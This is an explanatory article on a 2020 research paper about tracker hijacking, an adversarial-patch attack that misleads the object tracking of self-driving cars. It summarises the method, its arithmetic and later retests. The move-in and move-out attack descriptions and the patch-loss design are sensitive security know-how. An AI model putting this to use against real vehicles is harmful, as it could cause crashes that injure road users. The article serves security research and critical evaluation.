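# "Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough": the ICLR 2020 paper on attacking multiple object tracking in self-driving cars

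## What is the paper, and how does a self-driving car keep track of other vehicles?

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020), by Jia, Lu and colleagues, is a computer-security paper about the camera systems of self-driving cars. Such a car detects the vehicles in each camera frame and then performs multiple object tracking (MOT), which links the detections from successive frames into one path per vehicle. Jia and colleagues argue that an attack that only makes the detector miss a car will usually leave its tracked path unchanged, because tracking is designed to compensate for detection errors. They estimate that such an attack would have to work in more than 98% of frames to succeed. They propose an attack called tracker hijacking, which shifts a car's detected position for a few frames so that the tracking software's error correction moves the path away from the real vehicle.

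The attack uses an adversarial example, an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Often the alteration is too small to see. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, shows a picture of the Alps that a classifier labels correctly with 94% confidence, and an altered copy that it labels a dog with 99.99% confidence. An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera, so researchers who study driving have turned to adversarial patches, which confine the alteration to one area of the image, such as a sticker on a stop sign or on the back of a car. A patch can be plainly visible to people because it only has to mislead the software.

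### From a Baidu preprint to an ICLR paper

The work began at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. In May 2019 Yunhan Jia, Yantao Lu, Junjie Shen, Qi Alfred Chen, Zhenyu Zhong and Tao Wei posted a preprint with the subtitle "First Adversarial Attack against Multiple Object Tracking". Jia, Lu, Zhong and Wei listed their affiliation as Baidu X-Lab, where the company does security research, and Shen and Chen listed the University of California, Irvine. Jia, Zhong and Wei had already presented adversarial patches against object detectors at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2018, so the new argument challenged some of their own earlier work. They later tested that attack as an example of one that ignores tracking.

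In June 2019 the six presented the work at two workshops in Long Beach, California. They showed a poster at *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019), held on 14 June at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop programme lists it as "Attacking Multiple Object Tracking using Adversarial Examples", but the poster is titled *Fooling Object Detection is Not Enough*. They gave a talk at the other workshop, which was part of the computer-vision conference CVPR.

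ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, published a version in 2020 that drops "First" from the title but still claims to be the first study of attacks on the whole chain from detection to tracking. Hao Chen of the University of California, Davis, joined as a seventh author. The paper now lists only Zhong under Baidu X-Lab, with Jia as an independent researcher, Lu at Syracuse University and Wei at Peking University. Speaker biographies partly explain these changes. InfoconDB, an archive of security conferences, describes Jia as a senior security scientist at X-Lab and Lu as a Syracuse doctoral student interning there. HITB, a security conference, introduced Wei as the head of X-Lab and a former associate professor at Peking University.

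The main results are the same in the preprint and the ICLR paper, but the affiliations changed. "A Baidu paper" is a fair description of where the work came from, but it fits the published version less well, since six of the seven authors there list other affiliations and the acknowledgements include funding from the US National Science Foundation. The claim to be the first adversarial attack on MOT is consistent with *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), a paper on attacking image sensors, which also dates the first such attack to 2019. That paper describes the target of the 2019 attack as a system built on YOLOv3, a popular object detector, which fits this work.

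### One camera frame on its way to the planner

Jia and colleagues attack a design called tracking-by-detection, in which a detector finds the objects in each image and a tracker links them over time. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, still describe this as a dominant framework, and *TrackShield* (2026), a paper on defending trackers, treats it as the conventional arrangement for cameras in self-driving cars. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced a very simple version, SORT, in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* and tested it on pedestrians. SORT compares only the position and size of the boxes around objects, not what the objects look like. Jia and colleagues chose a closely related tracker because two real self-driving platforms, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, also match boxes by how much they overlap.

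Suppose a car is driving ahead and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. For each frame, the detector (YOLOv3 in the paper's experiments) returns a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it finds. Each box has a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. The list doesn't link the car's box to its box in the previous frame.

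Making that link is the tracker's job. For every object it follows it stores a track, which holds the object's position and velocity; Jia and colleagues call each of these tracks a "tracker". Before the new boxes come into play, the tracker moves every track forward to where its object ought to be by now. It does this with a Kalman filter, a method that predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In the paper's filter a track has four numbers: the position of the box's centre along the two axes of the image, and the velocity along each. The predict step assumes that the velocity has not changed since the last frame:

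predicted position = last position + velocity × time between frames

If the centre of the car's box was at pixel 600, counting from the left, and moving right at 4 pixels a frame, the prediction for the next frame is 604. The filter also keeps a variance, P, which measures how far off its estimate may be. Each prediction adds to P because the car may have braked or swerved. The width and height of the box go through a simpler smoothing step, as in Apollo.

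Now the tracker has a set of predicted boxes and a set of detected ones, and it has to decide which belong together. It scores each possible pair by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the detector puts the car's centre at pixel 610, six pixels from the prediction, and both boxes are 120 pixels wide and equally high, they share 114 pixels of width and together span 126. Their IoU is therefore 0.90, a clear match.

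Matching is easy with one car on the road, but in traffic one detection can overlap several tracks. Suppose track A overlaps detection 1 with an IoU of 0.6 and detection 2 with 0.5, while track B overlaps detection 1 with 0.5 and detection 2 with only 0.05. A tracker that always took the best pair first would give detection 1 to A and leave B with a box it barely overlaps. The Hungarian algorithm instead treats low overlap as a cost and finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost, as *Online and Real-time Object Tracking Algorithm with Extremely Small Matrices* (2020) sets out. If the cost of a pair is 1 minus its IoU, the first assignment has a total cost of 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35. Giving detection 2 to A and detection 1 to B lowers the total to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the algorithm picks that assignment. Bewley and colleagues add a minimum IoU, below which the tracker rejects a pair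 even if the algorithm has chosen it. A real car can therefore lose its own track if the track's predicted position is too far from it.

Once a box has a track, the filter runs its update step:

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

K is the Kalman gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the track moves towards the detection. The filter also uses the discrepancy between the detection and the prediction to correct its velocity estimate, and tracker hijacking depends on this correction. If a car is detected six pixels to the right of its predicted position, it was probably moving right faster than the filter had estimated, so the filter raises the velocity and the next prediction is further right.

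At the end of the cycle, the tracker outputs a list of tracks, each with an identity number, a class, a box and a velocity. The car's software merges these with data from its other sensors, predicts where surrounding vehicles will go, plans a path that avoids them and turns the plan into steering and braking. Because the planner uses tracks, not the raw list of boxes, a detection error affects the car's behaviour only if it changes a track.

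### How closely the track follows the detector

The size of K depends on a setting that Jia and colleagues call the measurement noise covariance, or cov. It is the engineers' estimate of how noisy the detector's positions are. For a single coordinate the relation is

K = P / (P + cov)

If P is 1 for the car with a predicted position of 604 and a detected position of 610, a cov of 0.01 makes K about 0.99 and moves the track to 609.9, almost to the detected position. A cov of 1 moves it halfway, to 607, and a cov of 10 moves it only to about 604.5. According to Jia and colleagues, cov is usually between 0.01 and 10 in real systems, and engineers tune it to their detector's performance.

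A low cov lets the track respond quickly when a car swerves, but the detector's mistakes also affect it more. A high cov filters out the mistakes but makes the track slower to respond. In the paper's setup, cov is the same fixed number for every box in every frame, so the filter cannot give less weight to a box that looks doubtful. Some other trackers can do this to a degree. Yang and colleagues describe one, ConfTrack, that adjusts the correction according to the detector's confidence in the box.

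### When a track begins and when it ends

Detectors routinely report nonexistent objects and miss real ones. The tracker guards against each type of error with a count of frames.

The tracker filters out false detections using the hit count, H, which is the number of frames in which the detector must find an object before the object gets a track. If H is 6, a reflection that looks like a car for two frames never gets a track. Bewley and colleagues put each new track through this kind of probation, and start it with zero velocity and a large variance on the velocity because the object's motion is still unknown. The baseline tracker of Yang and colleagues also matches detections to established tracks first, then matches the remaining detections to candidates still on probation.

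To handle missed detections, the tracker keeps a track for up to R frames without a matching box, where R is called the reserved age. During those frames, the filter runs its predict step but skips the update, so the track keeps moving at its last known velocity.

Suppose the car's track is at pixel 620 and moves 4 pixels a frame when glare hides the car from the detector for three frames. The tracker moves the track to 624, 628 and 632. It predicts 636 for the next frame, and the detector finds the car again at 639. The two boxes overlap almost completely, with an IoU of about 0.95, so the tracker matches them and keeps the same identity number. The car stays in the planner's input throughout. If R were 1, the tracker would have deleted the track at the first miss. With H at 6, it would then have needed six detections of the returning car to create a new track, and the car would have been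 missing from the planner's input for eight frames, or about a quarter of a second.

Jia and colleagues set R to two seconds' worth of frames and H to a fifth of a second's worth, which at 30 frames a second makes R = 60 and H = 6. The 98% figure assumes this R. They take these values from a 2018 tracking paper by Ji Zhu and colleagues and call them recommended, but they note that real deployments tend to use smaller ones, and they run some of their tests with R = 5 and H = 2. SORT keeps a track for only one frame without a detection. Bewley and colleagues set the limit that low partly because constant velocity predicts real motion poorly, so a track that continues for long without detections is likely to end up in the wrong place. A large R protects the planner when the detector briefly misses an object, but it also keeps tracks on the road after their objects have gone or turned off.

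## Why can an attack fool the detector and still leave the track unchanged?

A tracker maintains an object's track through missed detections, whether glare or an adversarial patch caused them. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that an attack that only hides an object from the detector needs a success rate of at least 98%, which they say no attack in the literature had reached.

Earlier researchers had reported how often the detector failed, which doesn't show whether a track changed or whether a car would have driven any differently. "Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough" criticizes that evidence, but it doesn't claim that self-driving cars are safe. Most of the paper describes an easier way to attack the tracker.

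### What earlier attacks had measured

Most of the earlier work used stop signs, and the first attacks had limited success. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), printed signs with altered pixels fooled a detector only from particular distances and angles. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that signs that had fooled an image classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors. The classifier had received a picture cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene.

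Attacks designed for detectors soon did better. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) introduced a "disappearance attack", in which a poster or a set of stickers makes a detector ignore a real stop sign, and a "creation attack", in which stickers make it report a sign where there is none. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended both to distances of up to 25 metres and called them hiding and appearing attacks.

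The 72% success rate that Jia and colleagues cite comes from a road test in that paper. Zhao and colleagues fixed a phone inside a car, drove past a stop sign with stickers on it at about 30 km/h, and ran the detector on the video. It missed the sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. The test had no tracker, and nothing steered or braked in response. Zhao and colleagues wrote that an attack should work on most frames, if not all. But a tracker's response depends on whether the misses came one after another, which a percentage of all frames doesn't show.

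### Where the 98% comes from

The argument starts from the reserved age, R, which Jia and colleagues set to 60 frames. To delete the track, the attack must hide the object for 60 frames in a row, because one matching detection restarts the count. An attack that fails once in every 60 frames can therefore go on for ever without deleting anything, and its success rate is

59 / 60 = 98.3%

A single detection preserves the track only if the detected box still overlaps the predicted one. If the car's heading changes while the object is hidden, the two boxes may no longer match. This is why detection-only attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time in Jia and colleagues' tests, even with fewer than 60 frames.

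The division doesn't show how likely an attack at 98.3% is to work. A further calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea. Suppose that each frame is an independent trial in which the attack hides the object with probability p. The chance that it hides the object in all of 60 given frames is p multiplied by itself 60 times:

chance of deleting the track = p⁶⁰

If an attack fools the detector in 98.3% of frames, its chance of succeeding in 60 frames in a row is only 36%. Raising that chance to 50% requires a per-frame success rate of 98.9%, and raising it to 95% requires 99.9%. At a per-frame rate of 72%, the chance is about 3 in a billion. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds, because any run of 60 successful frames is enough. Over 100 frames, the chance rises to 61% at a per-frame rate of 98.3% but stays negligible at 72%.

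An attack with a success rate above 98.3% must eventually delete the track, because a long enough video will contain at least one block of 60 frames with no detection. Below that rate, the result depends on the order of the frames in which the car is hidden or detected. An attack that hides a car for two seconds and then fails for one second has a success rate of only 67%, yet it deletes the track.

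Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results come closer to the requirement than 72%. They also filmed signs outdoors at roughly walking pace and reported the best stretch of 100 frames in each video. Against Faster R-CNN, three of their four sticker styles reached about 99% in that stretch. A single detection in 100 frames leaves at least 60 misses in a row unless it falls in the middle 20 frames. Jia and colleagues write that earlier work had never "even got close" to 98.3%, which is fair for the road test but too strong for these recordings.

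### The answer depends on R

The calculation is only as reliable as the choice of 60 frames. Jia and colleagues take their two-second rule from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019; first presented in 2018). Zhu and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best tracking score on the training videos of MOT16, a benchmark used mainly for tracking pedestrians, and did not recommend the rule for cars.

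Their tracker also differs in that it follows each person by appearance, and when it loses someone it compares new detections with stored pictures of that person. A tracker like this can wait two seconds because it can recognise somebody who comes out from behind an obstacle. The tracker in Jia and colleagues' experiments uses only the predicted position, which becomes less reliable with every frame.

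Real driving platforms use smaller values. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) list R = 6 and a hit count of H = 4 for Baidu's Apollo, and R = 5 and H = 3 for Autoware.AI. They use R = 40 for Zhu and colleagues' rule, or two seconds at 20 frames a second.

The table applies the same arithmetic to each value. The last two columns again assume that frames are independent and that the attack works in 72% of them.

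| R | Where the value comes from | (R − 1) / R | Chance of hiding the object in R given frames | Chance of at least one such run in 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Autoware.AI; also tested by Jia and colleagues | 80% | 19% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | Baidu Apollo | 83% | 14% | 99.6% |
| 40 | Zhu and colleagues, 20 frames a second | 97.5% | 2 in a million | 35 in a million |
| 60 | Zhu and colleagues, 30 frames a second | 98.3% | 3 in a billion | 3 in 100 million |

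With R = 60, the 72% attack has almost no chance of deleting the track, but with the Apollo setting it would almost certainly do so within a few seconds. The general point still holds, because a detection-only attack must cause an unbroken run of misses, and a frame-by-frame percentage doesn't show whether it did. The 98% figure does not apply to the platforms the paper names as real-world examples.

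The argument also doesn't cover appearing attacks. The tracker creates a track for a false object after H detections in a row, and H is only 6 even in the paper's stricter configuration. Zhao and colleagues' fake stop sign fooled the detector in 76% of frames on the straight road at 30 km/h. On the same assumptions, there is a 19% chance that any given six consecutive frames all contain a detection, and such a run is nearly certain within 100 frames. Jia and colleagues' own settings make creating a track for a fake object far easier than deleting a real object's track, although they call creating one directly "highly difficult".

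### Misses come in runs

Frames are not really independent, because two successive frames show almost the same scene. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Distance matters even more. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues filmed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and calculated the attack success rate for each stretch of road. One attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres, in 52% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, and in none between 5 and 15 metres.

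Such clustering helps the attacker get a long run of misses, but the run comes while the car is still far away. It also makes the average success rate hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues reproduced the 2018 disappearance attack against YOLOv2 and found an average success rate of 71%. Nearly all the successes came from beyond 15 metres, where this detector rarely or never found an ordinary stop sign either. If misses of the unaltered sign in their data are also counted as successes, that sign has a success rate of 66%.

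To test how these attacks would affect a car, Wang and colleagues fed the measured miss rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard steering and speed controllers. They drove it towards a stop sign ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with each of five combinations of attack and detector. The attacks had average success rates of between 5% and 71%, but the car never ran the stop sign. In each case the tracker had a track for the sign while the car could still brake in time. At 30 miles an hour the car had to start braking by about 15 metres from the sign, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

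This supports Jia and colleagues' general argument, but Wang and colleagues then showed that hiding attacks can overcome tracking. They redesigned the stickers to work best at the distances where a miss would affect braking, and the car ran the sign in about 70% of tests on average, up from zero. The new attacks still targeted only the detector, but they succeeded because it missed the sign at those distances.

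Other results in the same study depend on the settings. At 35 miles an hour with gentle braking, one of the original attacks made the car drive through the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's values for R and H, and in 50% with Autoware's. Harder braking brought both to zero. An older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs without being redesigned. One weakness of the method is that the simulator dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, so it kept the effect of distance but lost any tendency for neighbouring frames to fail together.

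### Did researchers start to measure tracking?

Jia and colleagues advised researchers to score attacks by tracking accuracy and to study how detection and tracking interact. Researchers were slow to follow this advice. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that published attacks for hiding road objects had been scored only on the detector. Much of the change since then has involved Qi Alfred Chen, who co-wrote the original paper, the 2023 study and two of the later ones.

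*SlowTrack*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2024), uses tracking to slow the car's software. Earlier delay attacks flooded the detector with false boxes, but detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass on. Ma and colleagues get round the cap by making false boxes appear in one region of the image for H frames, long enough to get tracks, and then moving on to another region. Each region's boxes return briefly before R frames have passed, so the tracker never deletes the old tracks while new ones pile up. Every extra track adds to the work of matching. The upper limit on that work grows with R, so the long reserved age that protects a car against hiding attacks also increases how much work this attack can add.

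On one common graphics card, YOLOv5 with a SORT tracker had a latency of 1,082 milliseconds under this attack, compared with 411 under the better of two older delay attacks that target only the detector. Ma and colleagues then added the measured delays to Apollo in a simulator, in two traffic scenarios with ten runs for each setup. The car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% under the two older attacks. This is good evidence that attacking detection and tracking together does more harm, though the simulated car received the delays directly and did not process attacked images.

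*Adversarial Tracking*, from a separate group at Newcastle University, reports partly conflicting results. The researchers attacked only the detector, YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, and measured the output of four trackers on simulated driving video from seven maps. One of their three measures, HOTA, combines how well a system finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3, it fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Another measure, MOTA, subtracts errors, as a share of the real objects, from 100%. The worst MOTA score was −773%, or nearly nine errors for every real object. The researchers concluded that attacking the detector alone is enough to break tracking.

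This doesn't contradict the arithmetic for hiding attacks, because the Newcastle attack alters the whole image and fills it with small false boxes, which only need to last long enough to get a track. The scores also count false objects heavily, so they can drop sharply even if the track of the car ahead is unchanged. When the researchers used one fixed pattern for all frames, the false objects were mostly birds or chairs, which a driving system that tracks vehicles would often discard. Tracking accuracy is therefore more relevant than detector error, but it still doesn't show what the car would do.

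The closest test of real products used traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published hiding attacks on four recent production cars, without access to the cars' software. They made stickers using two public detectors and drove towards stop signs and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park at 5 miles an hour. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both against the same car model's stop-sign display, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 52% that the original papers reported for attacks on detectors the attacker had not seen.

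Part of the explanation may be that some cars store detected signs for much longer than a track lasts. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. For a hiding attack, this is like having no limit on R, because a single detection at any point before the car reaches the sign defeats the attack. Cars can store signs this way because signs stay in place, but the same method would not work for vehicles, which move.

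To estimate the effect, they divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack has the same success rate f in every stretch, then

chance of hiding the sign = fᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and five stretches, the hiding attack has a 3% chance of success and the appearing attack 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to rates measured at different distances, the success rate of the 2018 disappearance attack fell from 57% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

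Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the road. All six attacks on the one car that did not remember signs failed, and the two successful attacks were on a car that did remember them. Stickers made for one detector often fail on another, which alone could explain many of the 28 failures.

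## How does tracker hijacking work, and what did the authors' tests show?

Hiding a car from the detector usually fails because the car's track is still close to the car when the detector finds it again. Tracker hijacking gives the track a false velocity that moves it away from the car. For one frame, the attack removes the car's true bounding box from the detector's output and adds a false box of similar shape, slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's existing track, and the Kalman filter updates the track's position and velocity to fit it. When the attack stops, the detector reports the true box again, but the tracker no longer matches that box to the track if the track has moved far enough.

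Jia and colleagues describe two ways to use tracker hijacking. In a move-in attack, the patch is on a vehicle parked at the roadside, and the false velocity carries its track towards the centre of the road, so the vehicle appears to the planner to be cutting in. The self-driving car might make an emergency stop and be hit from behind. In a move-out attack, the patch is on the back of the car ahead, and that car's track drifts off the road. The self-driving car might then hit the car ahead because it is missing from the planner's input.

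### Effects that outlast the attack

A successful attack leaves the tracker with a false track that matches no detection, so the tracker keeps it for up to R frames and moves it at the false velocity. The tracker treats the real car as a new object and gives it a track only after H detections. With R = 60 and H = 6 at 30 frames a second, the false track can last for 2 seconds, and the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds.

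A move-in attack therefore depends mostly on R, and a move-out attack mostly on H. At 50 km/h a car travels about 28 metres in 2 seconds but less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a move-out attack would have to happen at a critical moment or be repeated. Apollo's smaller values, R = 6 and H = 4, would shorten the move-in effect to 0.2 seconds and the move-out effect to 0.13 seconds at the same frame rate. Jia and colleagues did not test whether a planner would brake for an obstacle that appeared so briefly.

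### Choosing the false box

A larger shift produces a larger false velocity, but a box that is too far away will not match the track at all. Jia and colleagues express this trade-off as an optimisation problem:

maximise M(true box + δ, track)

subject to M ≤ λ and IoU(true box + δ, patch) > γ

Here δ is the shift, M is the matching cost, which is high when two boxes overlap little, and λ is the highest cost the tracker accepts for a match. The best false box is therefore one whose matching cost is as high as the tracker will accept. The condition with γ requires the false box to overlap the patch, because a patch most easily affects the detector's output nearby.

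The algorithm finds the shift by moving the box step by step in the chosen direction, checking both conditions each time and keeping the last position that meets them. It then alters the frame, runs the tracker on the result and checks whether the car's true box would still match its track in the next frame. If it would, the algorithm attacks that frame too. Otherwise the hijack has worked and the algorithm stops.

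Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, point out that the attacker must know the detector's internal workings and the tracks that the victim's car currently holds. The car doesn't normally expose its tracks, and the ICLR paper doesn't discuss how an attacker would obtain them. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *F&F Attack*, warn that attacks on the matching step may need a design specific to each model. Jia and colleagues expected their search for the false box to work on trackers that compare appearance as well as overlap, but they tested only matching by IoU.

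### A worked example

Suppose a car stays still in the image at pixel 0, its box is 100 pixels wide, and the tracker rejects any pair with an IoU below 0.3. The attacker shifts the box by 50 pixels. The false box and the predicted one share 50 pixels of width and together span 150, so their IoU is 0.33 and the tracker accepts the match. If the shift were 54 pixels, the IoU would fall just below 0.3 and the tracker would reject the match.

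The next step depends on how strongly the filter corrects the track. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A responsive filter might correct the position by 0.8 of the error and the velocity, in pixels per frame, by 0.5 of it. The track then moves to 40 and gains a velocity of 25 pixels per frame, so the next prediction is at 65. The true box is still at 0, and its IoU with the prediction is 35/165, or 0.21. That is too low for a match, so a single attacked frame is enough to separate the track from the true box.

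With corrections of 0.5 and 0.2, the track moves only to 25 and gains a velocity of 10, so the next prediction is 35. The true box has an IoU of 0.48 with that prediction, so if the attack stopped now, the tracker would match the true box, and the filter would pull the track back to 17.5 and cut its velocity to 3. The attacker therefore has to keep the car hidden for two more frames, in which the filter only predicts and the track drifts by 10 pixels per frame.

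| Frame | Responsive filter | Slower filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts 0; matches the false box at 50 | Predicts 0; matches the false box at 50 |
| 2 | Predicts 65; true box returns and fails to match (IoU 0.21) | Predicts 35; true box would match (IoU 0.48), so the attack hides it |
| 3 | – | Predicts 45; true box would match (IoU 0.38), so the attack hides it |
| 4 | – | Predicts 55; true box returns and fails to match (IoU 0.29) |

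Hiding the car without the false box would achieve nothing in this example, because the track would have zero velocity, stay at pixel 0 and match the true box perfectly even after 59 missed frames.

A false track could cross the lane and leave the other side well before the tracker deletes it after 2 seconds. At 25 pixels a frame, it would travel 1,500 pixels in those 60 frames, and even at 10 pixels a frame it would travel 600.

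"Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough" attributes the weakness to the Kalman filter, saying that the filter relies more on a detection the further it lies from the prediction. A standard filter doesn't work that way. In the equations in the paper's appendix, the gain, which is the weight given to a detection, does not depend on the size of the error. But the correction is proportional to the error, so a box 50 pixels away moves the track ten times as far as a box 5 pixels away. The filter has no rule for discounting a jump that a real car could hardly make, so only the matching threshold limits the false shift.

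### Making the detector report the false box

So far the attacker has simply been able to choose the detector's output. In practice the patch has to produce it. Jia and colleagues generate the patch by repeatedly adjusting the pixels inside the patch area to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the one the attacker wants:

total loss = erasing loss + weight × fabricating loss

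A detector such as YOLOv3 produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for each class. It then keeps the strongest candidate for each object and discards its near-duplicates. The erasing loss falls as the candidates' confidence and their probability of being the target class, such as "car", fall. The fabricating loss falls as the candidates' centre, width and height approach those of the false box, and as their confidence and probability of being a car rise.

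These two aims conflict. As the paper prints the formulas, both losses apply to the same candidates, namely all those that contain the centre of the false box. The erasing loss pushes their confidence C towards 0, and the fabricating loss pushes it towards 1. The parts of the total that depend directly on confidence are

C² + weight × (1 − C)²

which is smallest when C = weight / (1 + weight). With a weight of 1, that is a confidence of only 0.5. With a weight of 0.1 it is 0.09, which would probably erase the false box along with the true one. A high weight protects the false box but does little to remove the true one. The attacker therefore has to find a weight that works.

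The fabricating loss is needed only in the first attacked frame, which gives the track its false velocity. Jia and colleagues then set its weight to 0, and the attack just hides the car, as earlier attacks did. They argue that hijacking is therefore not much harder to optimise than hiding. This is true of the later frames, but the hijacking depends on the first one, where the patch has to put a box in a particular place.

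### Twenty video clips

Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a large collection of driving videos. They hand-picked ten of these that suited a move-in attack and ten that suited a move-out attack. In each clip they labelled a target vehicle and marked a small area on its back for the patch. All the clips ran at 30 frames a second, and the detector was YOLOv3.

The authors counted an attack as successful if, after it stopped, the tracker could no longer match the target's detected box to any existing track. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) later used the same criterion in *ControlLoc*. An attack that meets it has made the tracker lose the vehicle, but the false track need not have entered the lane in a move-in attack or left the road in a move-out attack.

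On average, an attack needed to fool the detector in two to three consecutive frames. This held across the usual range of cov, the filter's noise setting, and different values of R and H. It makes sense that R and H had little effect, because an attack this short ends before even a reserved age (R) of five frames runs out, and H matters only after the tracker has lost the vehicle. With three attacked frames, the success rate was close to 100%.

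For comparison, Jia and colleagues ran the detection-only attack that members of the Baidu team had presented in 2018. It succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it hid the vehicle for at least R frames in a row. The number of frames that hijacking saves therefore depends on R. Hijacking takes three frames, compared with 60 when R = 60 and five when R = 5, which is closer to the settings of real platforms. Hijacking also has the advantage of leaving a moving false track behind, whereas a detection-only attack that lasts for R frames only deletes the real one.

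The tests used only 20 clips, ten for each scenario, so a single clip changes the overall success rate by five percentage points and the rate for its scenario by ten. Choosing the clips by hand was a reasonable way to get the two scenarios, but it means the results don't show how often an attacker would find a suitable target in ordinary traffic.

### Two results that are hard to explain

A single attacked frame was enough in 50% of cases with a cov of 0.1 and in 30% with a cov of 0.01. The filter's equations suggest the opposite order, because a lower cov makes the track follow a false box more closely. The authors also write in the appendix that a high cov makes the attack "a little bit harder", but they don't comment on the discrepancy. If both rates cover all 20 clips, they amount to ten successes and six, and the difference could be due to a few unusual clips or a reporting mistake.

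Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames than move-out attacks, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the direction of motion. As the self-driving car passes a parked vehicle, the vehicle drifts towards the edge of the image, while the attack pushes its track towards the centre. They argue that this large difference in velocity makes the true box harder to match when it returns.

This explanation is incomplete, because the original velocity cancels out in a constant-velocity filter that has estimated it correctly. If the still car in the worked example had been drifting left at 10 pixels a frame, the responsive filter's prediction and the car itself would both have been 10 pixels further left, and the gap would still have been 65 pixels. Perspective may explain the rest. A parked vehicle's drift speeds up as the camera approaches, so its true box moves outwards faster than the filter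 predicts, which adds to the gap that the attack creates. A car ahead that keeps roughly the same distance has much less of this extra motion.

### What counts as an attacked frame

The success rates apply only once the detector has been fooled. A rate of nearly 100% at three frames means that the tracker almost always loses the vehicle if the detector gives the attacker's chosen output three times in a row. The rate doesn't measure how often a patch produces that output. If a patch worked in half of all frames, independently in each, it would work in a given run of three frames only one time in eight. Ma, Wang and colleagues note in *WIP*, a 2023 work-in-progress paper, that Jia and colleagues did not evaluate how well their method of generating patches works.

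All the tests were also digital. Jia and colleagues used recorded video, so no camera filmed a printed patch, and the recorded car could not react to a false track. They did not measure system-level effects, meaning changes in the whole vehicle's behavior, such as braking or colliding. The emergency stops and crashes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the tracker's output.

Another difficulty for a physical attack is that the algorithm makes a new patch for every attacked frame, while a printed sticker cannot change between frames. Pan and colleagues estimate that shifting and hiding a box at will in consecutive frames requires at least two different patches. A screen on the back of the vehicle could display them in turn, but the attacker would have to time the change to the victim's camera, which takes a frame every 33 milliseconds.

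Jia and colleagues expected the method to work with physical patches if combined with existing techniques. One restricts the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce. Another, expectation over transformation, optimises the patch over many simulated conditions, such as different viewing angles and lighting, so that it does not depend on one exact image. They left applying both to future work.

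## What happened when other researchers retested the attack and built on it?

All three ICLR reviewers favoured accepting "Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough". One rated it "accept" (8 points) and two rated it "weak accept" (6 points), according to Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data* (2019). The other options were "weak reject" (3 points) and "reject" (1 point). The conference had removed the neutral option that year, the AI news site Synced (2019) reported. The paper's average score of 6.67 was a little above the 6.24 average for all accepted papers. The conference accepted 687 of 2,594 submissions, including this one as a poster, the most common category.

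A much less favourable retest appeared in 2025 in *ControlLoc*, where Ma and colleagues present a newer hijacking attack. The original paper's method of making patches worked in about 21% of digital trials and none of the physical ones. The *ControlLoc* patches made the tracker lose the vehicle in 98% of digital trials and 79% of physical ones, so the weakness in tracking is real even though the original patches rarely exploit it.

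### The missing test

In the 2023 work-in-progress paper that pointed out this gap, Ma and colleagues also tried a different patch generator on ten Berkeley Deep Drive clips suited to a move-out attack, altering two frames of each. The tracker lost the vehicle in nine clips with YOLOv3 as the detector and in eight with the camera detector from Baidu's Apollo, an average they report as 85%. This was a small digital test, and it didn't include the 2020 method for comparison.

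In *ControlLoc*, Ma and colleagues go further and write that the 2020 evaluation "relied on manually specifying" the positions of the boxes. If so, the original success rate of nearly 100% was measured by feeding false boxes directly to the tracker, without using a patch.

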